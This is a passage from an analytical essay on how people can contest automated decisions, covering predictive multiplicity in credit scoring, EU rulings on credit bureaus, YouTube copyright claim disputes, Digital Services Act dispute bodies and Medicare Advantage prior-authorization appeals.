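Equifax confirmed the problem that August. Four years later it agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action covering about 4 million people, while denying that it had broken the law (Manins, 2026, *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*). That is $25 a person before fees if everyone claims, but only people who file a claim will be paid. On 30 November 2026, consumers had four weeks left to file (Hurley, 2026, *Deadline nears to claim payment from Equifax's $100M credit score settlement*). The lawsuit alleged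 that Equifax had sent the wrong scores to lenders (Ayers, 2026, *Equifax Agrees to $100 Million Settlement Over Credit Score Error*). That allegation gave these consumers a better argument for standing than the 6,332 had in *Ramirez*.

Equifax could at least identify the mistake, because the program did not do what its designers intended. A score can also be arbitrary when the software works as designed.

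### Two good models, two answers

Suppose a lender has records of ten past borrowers and wants a rule for approving new ones. Model A approves anyone with a high income, and Model B approves anyone who has held the same job for a long time.

| Past borrowers | Number | Repaid | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, long in job | 3 | 3 | Approve | Approve |
| High income, new to job | 2 | 1 | Approve | Reject |
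| Low income, long in job | 2 | 1 | Reject | Approve |
| Low income, new to job | 3 | 0 | Reject | Reject |

Each model would have approved one person who defaulted and rejected one who repaid, so each is right about eight of the ten borrowers. A woman with a high income and a new job then applies. Model A approves her and Model B rejects her. The records do not show which model is right, since one of the two earlier borrowers like her repaid and the other did not. If the lender happens to use Model B, her rejection looks as definite as that of an applicant both models would reject.

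This is predictive multiplicity. In real systems, the differences between models often come from choices that nobody has strong reasons for, such as which past cases went into the training data or which random number started the training. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two ways to measure it, both of which compare a chosen model with all the alternatives that perform about as well:

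- *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one of the alternatives.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of decisions that would change if the organisation switched to a single alternative.

Suppose the lender uses Model A and has two alternatives, a strict model that requires both a high income and a long time in the job, and a lenient one that requires either. Each is also right about eight of the ten borrowers. The strict model changes the decision for the two people with high incomes and new jobs, and the lenient one changes it for the two with low incomes and a long time in the job. Discrepancy is 20% because switching to either model changes two of the ten decisions. Ambiguity is 40% because four people's results depend on which model the lender picks.

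Marx, Calmon and Ustun studied models that predict whether people arrested in Florida will be arrested again. Switching from the best model to one at most one percentage point less accurate could change over 17% of predictions, and 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one such model. Models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore give many people different predictions. These figures come from criminal justice and a particular kind of model, so they don't measure how many loan decisions are arbitrary.

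Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how stable a decision is for each individual. They trained many models in the same way on different random samples of the same data, and estimated the chance that any two would agree about a person. They call this *self-consistency*. If a share *q* of the models rejects someone, the chance that two of them agree is

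q² + (1 − q)²

The chance that two randomly chosen models agree about an applicant is 1 when every model rejects the person, 0.82 when nine-tenths do, and 0.5 when the models split evenly. With an even split, retraining the system would be like tossing a coin for that applicant. An average over all applicants would hide this, because most people may get the same answer every time while a few get a nearly random one.

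### Why an explanation does not show who is right

Lenders and researchers usually respond to opaque scores by offering explanations. One common kind, the *counterfactual*, identifies the smallest change to a person's details that would have altered the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a set of 1,000 old German loan applications. Their model rejected someone who asked for 1,344 marks, but would have accepted the same person for a larger loan of 1,382 marks.

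It makes little sense to approve a person only if they ask to borrow more, so the model has probably made a mistake. The mistake could be the rejection at 1,344 or the approval it would have given at 1,382. The explanation doesn't show which, and only a mistaken rejection would help the applicant.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove the point with a simple artificial example. Each applicant has a single measurement *x* between 0 and 1, the true chance of repayment equals *x*, and a lender should approve anyone whose chance is above 0.5. A badly fitted model estimates the chance as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2*x* otherwise.

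An applicant with *x* = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is rejected. A nearly identical applicant with *x* = 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is approved. Both have a poor chance of repaying, so the rejection is correct and the approval is an error. The rejected applicant could still reasonably complain that the lender is treating similar people differently.

Other explanation methods have the same limitation. LIME estimates whether each detail pushes the result up or down for people similar to the applicant. Anchors finds a set of conditions that almost always leads to the same decision for similar people. When an explanation from either method conflicts with common sense, it can reveal that the model is wrong about somebody similar to the applicant. Most models are wrong about somebody, so this is a reason to examine the decision more closely, not to reverse it.

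The German example also comes from a model that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately let fit its training data too closely. It was right in 68% of test cases, while approving every applicant would have been right in about 70%. A well-built system should produce fewer such oddities, so its applicants would have even less to object to.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Each of the three grounds on which Freiesleben and colleagues would reverse a decision gives a loan applicant something different to ask for.

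*Incorrect data* is the simplest. Sheppard's file listed a loan she did not owe. To show that such an error mattered, a person needs to know what result the model would have produced with the correct information. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose "what-if" access, which would let people run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. The lender could hardly object that the new result was unreliable, having used the same model to reject the applicant.

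*Overruling evidence* comes from outside the model. An accused student might produce handwritten notes, and a loan applicant with a new job might produce a long-term contract. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the lender interprets it perfectly. In practice, the lender has no formula for an employment contract, so the applicant has to persuade an employee, who may misinterpret or ignore the contract. Such evidence may also not exist. For example, an applicant who will repay the loan by winning the lottery cannot prove it now.

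*Predictive multiplicity* is the most novel of the three grounds. Suppose a lender could have trained 100 equally good models, of which 70 would reject an applicant and 30 would approve. If the evidence supports rejection, 30 of the models are wrong, and if it supports approval, 70 are. The lender in effect picked one of these models at random, so it had at least a 30% chance of picking one that was wrong about this applicant. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report the disagreement to each applicant.

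### When the models disagree and someone must decide

A lender has to either approve or reject an applicant, and disagreement among its models does not show which decision is right. If 50 of 100 models reject an applicant, a rejection has a 50% chance of being wrong, and so does an approval. The applicant has shown that the lender had no good reason to reject them, but not that it had a good reason to lend.

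The reported minimum can also leave out what an applicant most needs to know, which is whether most of the models approved or rejected them. If 90 of 100 models approve an applicant and the lender happened to use one of the other ten, the rejection looks like a fluke. If 90 reject the applicant, including the lender's, the rejection looks sound. The reported minimum is 10% in both cases.

If a lender reversed every rejection on which good models disagree, it would in effect adopt a more lenient model. In the table of ten borrowers, Model A approves five people, one of whom defaults. If the lender also approved everyone Model B accepts, it would still be right about eight of the ten, but it would lend to seven people and two would default. Because people appeal rejections and not approvals, reversals would only add approvals. The more lenient policy might be fairer, particularly if wrongful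 rejections do more harm than defaults, but disagreement between good models is not enough on its own to establish that.

When an organisation accuses someone, the burden of proof can determine what should happen if equally good models disagree. If half of a set of equally good detectors clear a student, the university has not proved anything and should drop the charge unless it has other evidence. Nobody presumes that a loan applicant will repay, so it is not as obvious what a lender should do when its models split the same way.

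The reason the models disagree also matters. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment. If every model's estimate falls between 78% and 82%, the applicant is a borderline case, and any cut-off will produce some of those. If the estimates range from 40% to 95%, the lender knows very little about the applicant. More information could then change the estimates considerably, so the lender has a strong reason to ask for it before deciding.

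Cooper, Lee and colleagues similarly recommend combining many models and having the system abstain when too few of them agree, so that a person or another procedure can take over. Majority voting also makes decisions more stable, since a vote of 70 to 30 would usually come out the same way if the lender retrained the models. But a stable decision can still be wrong, and the applicant wouldn't know that 30 models disagreed unless the lender disclosed it. Multiplicity is best treated as a reason for a proper review, in which the applicant's own evidence could decide the outcome.

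Applicants would have trouble using even this more modest ground by themselves, because they cannot train 100 models on a lender's private data. The lender would have to train them and would also choose which ones count as equally good, so it could make the disagreement among them look smaller by choosing a narrow set.

### What an applicant in the European Union can demand

The EU right to contest a decision covers only fully automated decisions. Credit bureaus could therefore argue that it did not apply to them, since they supplied a score and the lender decided what to do with it. The lender could not explain a score that the bureau had calculated.

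The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. An applicant could not get a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor assessment, and SCHUFA refused to reveal how it had weighted the person's data. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An applicant can therefore use these rights against the bureau, though they may not apply if the lender gives real weight to other information.

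An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles the bureau had actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the bureau claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

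The two rulings and the underlying law cover the three kinds of evidence unevenly.

| Evidence | What the applicant can demand | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data | A copy of the data, and correction of errors | Whether the applicant can test corrected data on the model |
| Overruling evidence | A review by a person, and a chance to put their side | How much weight the reviewer must give it |
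| Predictive multiplicity | An explanation of how the bureau produced the score | Whether it must say that other good models disagreed |

The Court suggested that a bureau might meet its duty by explaining how different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation helps applicants get a better result later more than it helps them contest the current one. A bureau could therefore satisfy the Court and still give applicants little they can use to contest a score.

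Freiesleben and colleagues read the law more generously, arguing that a right to understand a decision should include what-if access and information about multiplicity. They base this partly on the regulation's preamble, under which organisations should minimise the risk of errors. But they say only that people "arguably" have these rights, and neither ruling decided the point. Lenders would object to the cost of training extra models and to exposing their software. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation cannot support a meaningful challenge, perhaps it should not automate the decision.

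The duty to show disputed details to a regulator or court may prove more useful than the explanation, because a reviewer would see material that the bureau had not chosen for its own defence. The judges in the early Horizon cases never had such material. Somebody still has to bring the challenge, though. The Austrian customer went through a regulator and several courts over a €10 phone contract, which almost nobody would do for the money. But unlike the tribunal rulings in favour of Robodebt recipients, the judgment is public, so later applicants can cite it.

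## Copyright claims, strikes and account suspensions

When an uploader disputes an automated copyright claim on a YouTube video, the claimant decides whether the claim was right, much as a credit bureau usually accepts the answer of the company that supplied a disputed entry. An uploader who keeps objecting can receive a penalty against their whole channel.

In October 2026 a year-old company called Media Nov Records told YouTube that it owned a five-year-old recording by the musician Samantha Shokin. The recording was Shokin's own version of "Bre Petrunko", a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media, reports that Media Nov uploads large numbers of AI-generated videos to YouTube and sells a tool that files copyright takedowns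 automatically. YouTube removed Shokin's video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. Neither company answered her. When 404 Media emailed Media Nov, the company dropped the claim within minutes. It said the video had earned no money and had no views, although the video had been viewed 125,000 times.

*Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) describes public complaints as one of the main ways creators challenge platforms. But such complaints help only people who can get attention.

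### From a match to a strike

Content ID is the automated system that produces more than 99% of copyright actions on YouTube. Only approved rightsholders, such as film studios and record labels, can use it. In 2025, 7,626 had access and 4,454 made claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. A claim and a dispute go as follows:

1. The rightsholder gives YouTube a *reference file*, a copy of the song or film it says it owns, and chooses what should happen to videos that match.
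2. Software compares uploads with the reference files. When it finds a match, it places a claim on the video and applies the rightsholder's choice, which may be to block the video, to *monetise* it by taking its advertising revenue, or only to track its audience.
3. The uploader can dispute the claim. The claimant has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or demand the video's removal. If the claimant does not reply, the claim expires.
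4. If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader may be able to appeal, and the claimant has seven days to respond. For a blocked video, the uploader can skip the first dispute and start here.
5. To reject an appeal and keep the video down, the claimant must file a *copyright removal request*, which is a formal legal demand. If the request is valid, YouTube removes the video and gives the channel a *strike*. Three strikes within 90 days can cost the uploader the channel.
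6. The uploader can reply with a *counter notification*, a legal request to restore the video. The claimant must then file a lawsuit to keep it down.

A match is evidence that two recordings are alike, but it does not show who owns either one, whether the uploader has a licence, or whether the law allows the use without one. American law, for example, permits some copying for criticism under a rule called fair use. YouTube says in *Dispute a Content ID claim* that it lets claimants review both the dispute and the appeal because it does not know who has licensed what. The claimant knows what it has licensed, but it has a financial interest in the outcome and is no better placed than the uploader to judge fair use.

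Shokin's strike suggests that Media Nov filed a removal request, because a Content ID claim doesn't normally affect the channel. Far more people can file removal requests than can use Content ID, and 295,531 rightsholders filed them through YouTube's web form in 2025. YouTube's reviewers thought more than 6% of the requests through the form were probably false claims of ownership.

### Giving up with a good defence

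Rightsholders choose to monetise over 90% of Content ID claims. The video then stays online and the uploader loses only the advertising revenue, which for many people is little or nothing. Disputing the claim is free, but the claimant can file a removal request at any point in the process, so even a first dispute carries some risk of a strike. The risk is much higher on appeal, when the claimant must file a removal request to maintain the claim.

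Suppose a claim costs a creator $200 in advertising revenue, and the creator would pay $3,000 to avoid a strike because it brings the channel closer to termination. The creator thinks the claimant has a 90% chance of backing down on appeal. Ignoring the time it takes, an appeal would gain 0.9 × $200 = $180 on average and lose 0.1 × $3,000 = $300, so the creator should give up. An appeal would make sense only if the chance of success were above 93.75%. If the claim cost the creator $5,000 in revenue instead, a chance above 37.5% would be enough. A creator with a strong defence may therefore still give up when the video earns little.

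YouTube also discourages doubtful disputes. It tells uploaders to dispute a claim only if they are confident they have all the necessary rights, and warns that repeated or malicious abuse can bring penalties. People who rely on fair use can rarely be that confident, because courts decide it case by case. Uploaders who file a counter notification must sign it with their full legal name, and YouTube forwards it to the claimant (*Submit a copyright counter notification*). This may stop people who post anonymously from filing one.

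Meanwhile, it has become easier to give in to a claim. An uploader can remove the claimed material, and *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* (Rijo, 2026) reports that creators outside the European Economic Area can now replace a claimed song with an AI-generated instrumental. Both options are recourse, because the uploader accepts the claim and changes the video. The swap suits someone who used a hit song as background music without permission, but it would have been useless to Shokin, whose video consisted of the song.

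### What the dispute figures measure

TorrentFreak took the figures for 2025 from YouTube's own transparency report.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368 | |
| Disputed by the uploader | 12,840,608 | 0.51% of claims |
| Ended in the uploader's favour | About 8.7 million | 67% of disputes |
| Reached the point where the claimant had to sue | 10,698 | 0.08% of disputes |

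Uploaders won two-thirds of disputes, but like any overturn rate, this does not show how many of the undisputed claims are wrong.

The 67% is not even an error rate for the disputed claims, because no neutral person judged them. In its report for the second half of 2023, YouTube explained that disputes ended in the uploader's favour either because the claimant released the claim or because it did not respond in time. A company might let a valid claim lapse if the video had too few views to justify an employee's time. The remaining third is no more reliable as a measure, because YouTube counts a dispute as resolved for the claimant whenever the claimant upholds its own claim, according to the company's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*.

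The low dispute rate also doesn't show that Content ID is accurate. Uploaders successfully disputed 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. YouTube's figures don't rule out that 5% of the undisputed claims were also wrong, which would mean another 125 million errors, about 14 for every one that an uploader got reversed.

Uploaders contested 9.9% of removals made through the web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. Part of the difference is that false claims are more common through the web form. But an uploader whose video is already down, with a strike on the channel, also has more to gain from objecting and less to lose. The small sums at stake and the fear of a strike probably both contribute to the low rate for Content ID.

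Uploaders who appealed after their disputes were rejected won 75% of those appeals, which suggests that many claimants had rejected disputes without being willing to make a formal legal demand. Of the 10,698 claims that reached the last stage, fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit, so nearly all of those uploaders should have got their videos back. Very few uploaders persisted, though, and those who did probably had unusually strong cases.

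### An outside test of Content ID

Researchers can measure errors without relying on disputes by uploading videos that they already know should or should not be flagged. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos privately and recorded which ones Content ID flagged. They report rates of 45% for both over-enforcement (flagging videos that should have been left alone) and under-enforcement (missing videos that should have been flagged).

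They found that Content ID's matching technology was advanced, and blamed most of the errors on YouTube's rules about who can use it. Copyright trolls, who claim material they have no right to, drove the over-enforcement. Major record labels used Content ID more effectively than independent ones. The system also did not account for differences in copyright protection between countries.

The over-enforcement rate of 45% is the share of videos with free-to-use music that Content ID flagged in the test. The share of claims that are wrong also depends on how many uploads use such music. Suppose people upload 1,000 videos with music, of which 900 use protected songs without permission and 100 use songs that are free for anyone to use. At the rates in the test, Content ID would flag 55% of the 900, or 495 videos, and 45% of the 100, or 45 videos. Only 45 of the 540 claims, about 8%, would be wrong.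 If the uploads were split evenly, 45% of the claims would be wrong. The mix of real uploads is unknown and the researchers chose their own test videos, so their result can't be used to estimate how many of the 2.5 billion claims were wrong. It does show that people who use free material can face a high risk of a false claim, even if false claims are rare overall.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

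The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users more ways to object when a platform removes a post or suspends an account. The platform must explain its decision and tell the user how to challenge it. The user can complain to the platform, which cannot rely on automation alone to decide the complaint. They can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, or go to court.

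Users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The nearly 50 million reversals far outnumber the corrections in any of the benefit or credit schemes, although most involved much less than a family's income. Some would have happened without the Digital Services Act, because many platforms already offered appeals before it required them.

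The 30% covers only appealed decisions, and the platforms were reviewing their own decisions. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions rather than the law on illegal content. The company that wrote the rule therefore usually interprets it, both when it removes the post and when the user complains.

### Who pays for an outside review

Article 21 of the DSA sets up the independent bodies. They normally have 90 days to decide. The platform must engage with them in good faith but does not have to follow their rulings.

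The platform pays the dispute settlement body's fee whether it wins or loses. Cullen International's *Digital Services Act certification process for out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) explains that the user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and that the platform must refund this fee and reasonable expenses if the user wins. A user who loses does not owe the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. In the expected-value formula, *L* is zero and *C* is little more than the time it takes to fill in a form, so almost any chance of a useful ruling makes a dispute worthwhile.

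Yet few people take their dispute to an outside body. Platforms rejected about 115 million internal appeals in two years, while Appeals Centre Europe, one of the larger bodies, received about 24,000 disputes in a year. It covers only six platforms, but even counting the other bodies' cases, well under 1% of the people who lost an internal appeal could have asked for an outside review. Appeals Centre Europe blames platforms for not telling users clearly that the bodies exist. TikTok promised changes by the end of 2025, but did not reply when the bodies asked about them that December. Many users have probably also decided that a deleted comment is not worth the effort of filling in another form.

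### Seven thousand rulings by default

Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the decision followed the platform's own policies, taking human rights into account. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user without a review. These default decisions made up 72% of its rulings between April 2025 and March 2026. The figures below come from its *Transparency Report*, with rough estimates of how the 7,378 default decisions divide between the three kinds of dispute.

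| Dispute | Decided by default | Decided after review | Reviewed decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | About 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported content left online | About 1,100 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| All disputes | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

The default rule puts the burden on the platform, which holds the evidence, whereas in Michigan and Britain silence counted against the claimant. But a default ruling does not establish that the platform was wrong. Users won 88% of all decisions, including defaults, compared with 59% of those that Appeals Centre Europe could review.

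The gap is widest for suspended accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible suspension disputes. If the roughly 5,000 default cases had gone the same way as the reviewed ones, about 1,750 users would have won and 3,250 lost. The number of wins could be an underestimate, since platforms may have sent the content mainly when they expected to win.

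Platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content, even though the user has supplied the details that the platforms agreed were enough to identify it. Sometimes they send only the short description from the user's profile. In some cases, the platform may have no offending post to send, for example if it suspended the account because it thought the owner was fake. Appeals Centre Europe asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but most of the suspended users had supposedly broken rules about accounts. The platform should still have some evidence, but the reviewer would need to ask for something other than a post.

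### Rulings that platforms ignore

A default ruling does little for a user if the platform ignores it. Appeals Centre Europe does not get consistent information about what platforms do with its decisions, and frustrated users write to it every week. It was able to review more than 1,000 hate speech disputes brought by three civil society groups, and it ruled against the platforms in 68% of them. It knew of only a handful of those rulings that the platforms had carried out.

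User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, systematically asks platforms about this. Eder, Russo and colleagues report the results in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Two of them work at User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software.

| Measure | All platforms | TikTok | LinkedIn | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome matched the body's recommendation | 64.9% | Almost 90% | Not given | About 13% |
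| User got what they asked for | Not given | 69% | 53% | Below 7% |

The 64.9% figure makes the system look better than it is, because it includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. The difference between TikTok and Meta is more informative. Their results were very different under the same law and the same dispute body, so a ruling's effect depends heavily on the platform's willingness to act on it.

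Platforms also correct some decisions before User Rights makes a ruling, because User Rights begins each case by sending the platform the user's explanation and inviting it to reconsider. Such corrections ended 35.8% of completed cases, although the share was above half at one platform and about 2% at another.

YouTube also sets a 30-day limit in Content ID disputes, but its default rule works better than Appeals Centre Europe's. If the claimant does not answer in time, the claim expires and YouTube lifts it from the video without needing the claimant's cooperation. At Appeals Centre Europe, a user wins by default when the platform does not answer, but only that platform can carry out the ruling. The platform owes the fee whichever side wins, so losing by default may cost it nothing extra.

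### The experiment behind the law

The idea for these bodies drew partly on a laboratory experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019. Participants played a game that imitated content moderation, in which a provider decided what to remove and users could object. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that providers made more accurate decisions when Fiala and Husovec added an independent dispute body.

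The experiment's result depended on who paid for disputes. Users paid a substantial fee to complain, and the provider refunded it and paid the dispute body only if the user won. The European Commission proposed a similar arrangement in 2020, but the current system differs from the experiment in several ways.

| | Experiment | DSA in practice |
|---|---|---|
| User pays to file | A substantial fee | Nothing |
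| Platform pays if the user wins | The body's fee and the user's refund | The body's fee |
| Platform pays if the user loses | Nothing | The body's fee |
| Ruling | Binding | Non-binding |

In the experiment, a provider could avoid the cost of a dispute by deciding correctly. Suppose a review costs €100 and the user's fee is €20. Under the experimental rule, a platform would pay €120 if its decision was wrong and nothing if it was right. Under the DSA as it works now, the platform pays €100 either way, so making fewer mistakes saves it money only if that leads to fewer disputes.

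The refundable fee also discouraged weak complaints, because only users who lost ended up paying it. The DSA still allows a nominal fee, but users choose which body hears their case, so a body that charges is at a disadvantage. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it. An Italian body dropped its €10 fee, and Hungary's regulator abolished a fee of about €10 in March 2026, calling it a barrier to access.

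The experiment therefore tested a different system from the one Europe has. It was also a laboratory game, so participants did not face two practical problems that have turned out to matter a great deal: discovering that the dispute body exists and sending it files from a large company's records.

### Cost, abuse and inconsistent bodies

Sullivan and colleagues argue that free disputes reward quantity over quality. They write from the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry group whose members include platforms that pay the fees, but the concern is reasonable. The dispute bodies depend on income from cases, and users choose between them, so a body could attract more business by ruling for users more often. However, Appeals Centre Europe sided with the platform in 41% of the cases it reviewed, and in about two-thirds of those over suspended accounts.

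Free access could also invite abuse. About half of the disputes sent to Appeals Centre Europe were ineligible, as were 4,281 of the 8,749 cases at User Rights. Many of the people who filed them seem to have been confused, since about half of the cases User Rights rejected fell outside the scope of Article 21. Bulk filing is not necessarily abusive either. After a Champions League football match in March 2026, a non-profit submitted hundreds of disputes over racist comments on Instagram. Appeals Centre Europe had reviewed 20 of these disputes by the time of its report, and ruled in all 20 that Meta should have removed the comments.

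Restoring a refundable fee would make more sense if rulings were binding. Suppose a suspended user has a 35% chance of a favourable ruling and otherwise loses a €10 fee. The expected cost is 0.65 × €10 = €6.50. If the platform always complied with favourable rulings, a dispute would be worthwhile for anyone who valued the account at more than about €19. If it complied with only one in ten, the account would have to be worth more than about €186. At that compliance rate, a small fee would deter many people with good cases, most of whom already had little to gain.

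The strongest argument against binding rulings is that they would let private bodies, instead of courts, make decisions about speech and property. Experts and policymakers raised this during the negotiations, and legislators responded by making the rulings non-binding. A narrower rule would require a platform to restore an account only until it produced its evidence, but this would also put some scammers back online whenever a platform could not find that evidence.

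User Rights found against platforms in 72.1% of the cases it reviewed in substance, compared with 59% at Appeals Centre Europe. Their caseloads differ, so this doesn't prove that either body favours users more. The limits on which cases they accept matter more to an individual user. Appeals Centre Europe does not take copyright disputes or cases about hacked accounts, so an EU musician in Shokin's position would have to find another body or go to court. YouTube maintains that comments fall outside the DSA.

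The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study published in November 2026, identifies problems with eligibility, fees, the implementation of rulings, the exchange of case information and how platforms tell users about the dispute bodies. It recommends more consistent procedures and closer cooperation. On 4 December the Commission asked the public for evidence on how the DSA is working, including the dispute bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

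## Health insurance denials in the United States

Medicare Advantage is the private version of the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Its insurers must send any patient's appeal they reject to an independent reviewer, whether or not the patient asks, while a European who loses an internal appeal at an online platform must find an outside dispute body and file again. Medicare Advantage also publishes figures on denials and appeals, and federal inspectors have checked a random sample of denials that includes ones nobody appealed.

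### Prior authorization and software

*Prior authorization* means that an insurer must agree to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. A doctor or hospital sends a request with medical records, and the insurer decides whether the treatment is necessary and covered. Insurers use this process to control costs and avoid care of little value. In Medicare Advantage, 99% of members need prior authorization for some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Medicare Advantage insurers receive a fixed sum per member, so they have a financial reason to refuse requests.

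Software can check a request against coverage rules, predict how long a patient will need care, or prepare refusals for a doctor to approve. In 2025, large insurers typically answered a standard request in about a day. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) attributes this speed partly to AI and electronic systems. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they decided with such technology. Current figures measure how insurers treat patients but not how often software was to blame, because they do not separate decisions made with this technology from the rest.

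### The path of an appeal

For a Medicare Advantage patient, a request and appeal go as follows:

1. The doctor or hospital asks the insurer to approve the treatment. Since January 2026 the insurer has had seven days to answer a standard request, half the previous limit, and it has 72 hours for an urgent one.
2. If the insurer refuses, the patient can go without the treatment, pay for it, or appeal. A doctor or relative can appeal for them.
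3. The insurer reviews its own decision, often with more records from the doctor.
4. If the insurer still refuses, the case goes automatically to the independent reviewer.

A patient who wins a dispute can still be harmed by the delay. When insurers refused a transfer from hospital to another facility, they delayed care by five to six days on average, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). Many members pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital. In the expected-value formula, *B* shrinks each day because a later approval is worth less to someone who needs rehabilitation now.

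Patients may also be too ill to appeal. Those recovering from strokes or brain injuries in rehabilitation hospitals may depend on a relative or a hospital employee to notice the deadline and write the letter.

### What an overturn rate leaves open

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests and fully or partly denied 4.1 million of them. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, which is 9.3% of all denials.

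Suppose that somebody had appealed every denial. If all the extra appeals had failed, the share reversed would have stayed at 9.3%. If all of them had succeeded, it would have been 9.3% + 88.5% = 97.8%. The published figures fit any value in between. In general, if *a* is the appeal rate and *r* the overturn rate, the share lies between

ar and ar + (1 − a)

The two limits differ by 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate raises both limits by the same amount.

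The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published two reports in June 2026 on care after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals, which take patients with several serious conditions. Both use requests made in June 2024 to 19 insurers, which together cover 86% of Medicare Advantage members. The last two columns below apply the formula to the reports' figures.

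| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Lowest possible share reversible | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |

The overturn rate for skilled nursing is more than twice the rate for the two kinds of hospital, but the lowest possible shares of wrong denials differ by only about four percentage points. Most conclusions about skilled nursing denials that seem to follow from the 95% overturn rate depend on assumptions about the 82% that nobody appealed.

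### What a reversal means

An insurer may reverse a denial because it misjudged the case or because the doctor later supplied a missing document. If a document was missing, the original denial could have been reasonable on the evidence available. KFF notes that its data cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

A doctor may send new documents even when the first request was complete. In one case the inspector general examined, a cancer patient waited five weeks for a CT scan while the doctor sent more information and appealed. Three independent doctors later agreed that the original request had contained enough to justify the scan. Another insurer asked for records it already had of a patient's earlier treatment.

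An insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid independent review, because a reviewer's disagreement counts against the plan's star rating, a public measure of quality. KFF suggests that insurers that expect few appeals may prefer to reverse the few denials that are appealed. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, overturned 99.7% of its appealed skilled nursing denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. At that rate, whether a patient gets the care after a denial depends mostly on whether someone appeals.

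Insurers dispute that these figures are cause for concern. MedCity News (2026) reports that AHIP, their trade association, accused the inspector general of ignoring wide variation in the cost and quality of post-hospital care. Another industry group said that the data were old and that insurers had since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. With fewer requirements, many patients would avoid the process, but the remaining denials could still be wrong.

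### A random sample of denials

Reviewers can learn about unappealed denials by checking a random sample of cases. The HHS Office of Inspector General did this for its 2022 report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. It sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, then excluded three that did not qualify. Specialists in Medicare's rules checked each file. If a case turned on medical need, a doctor also reviewed it, and three doctors had to agree before the office counted the treatment as necessary.

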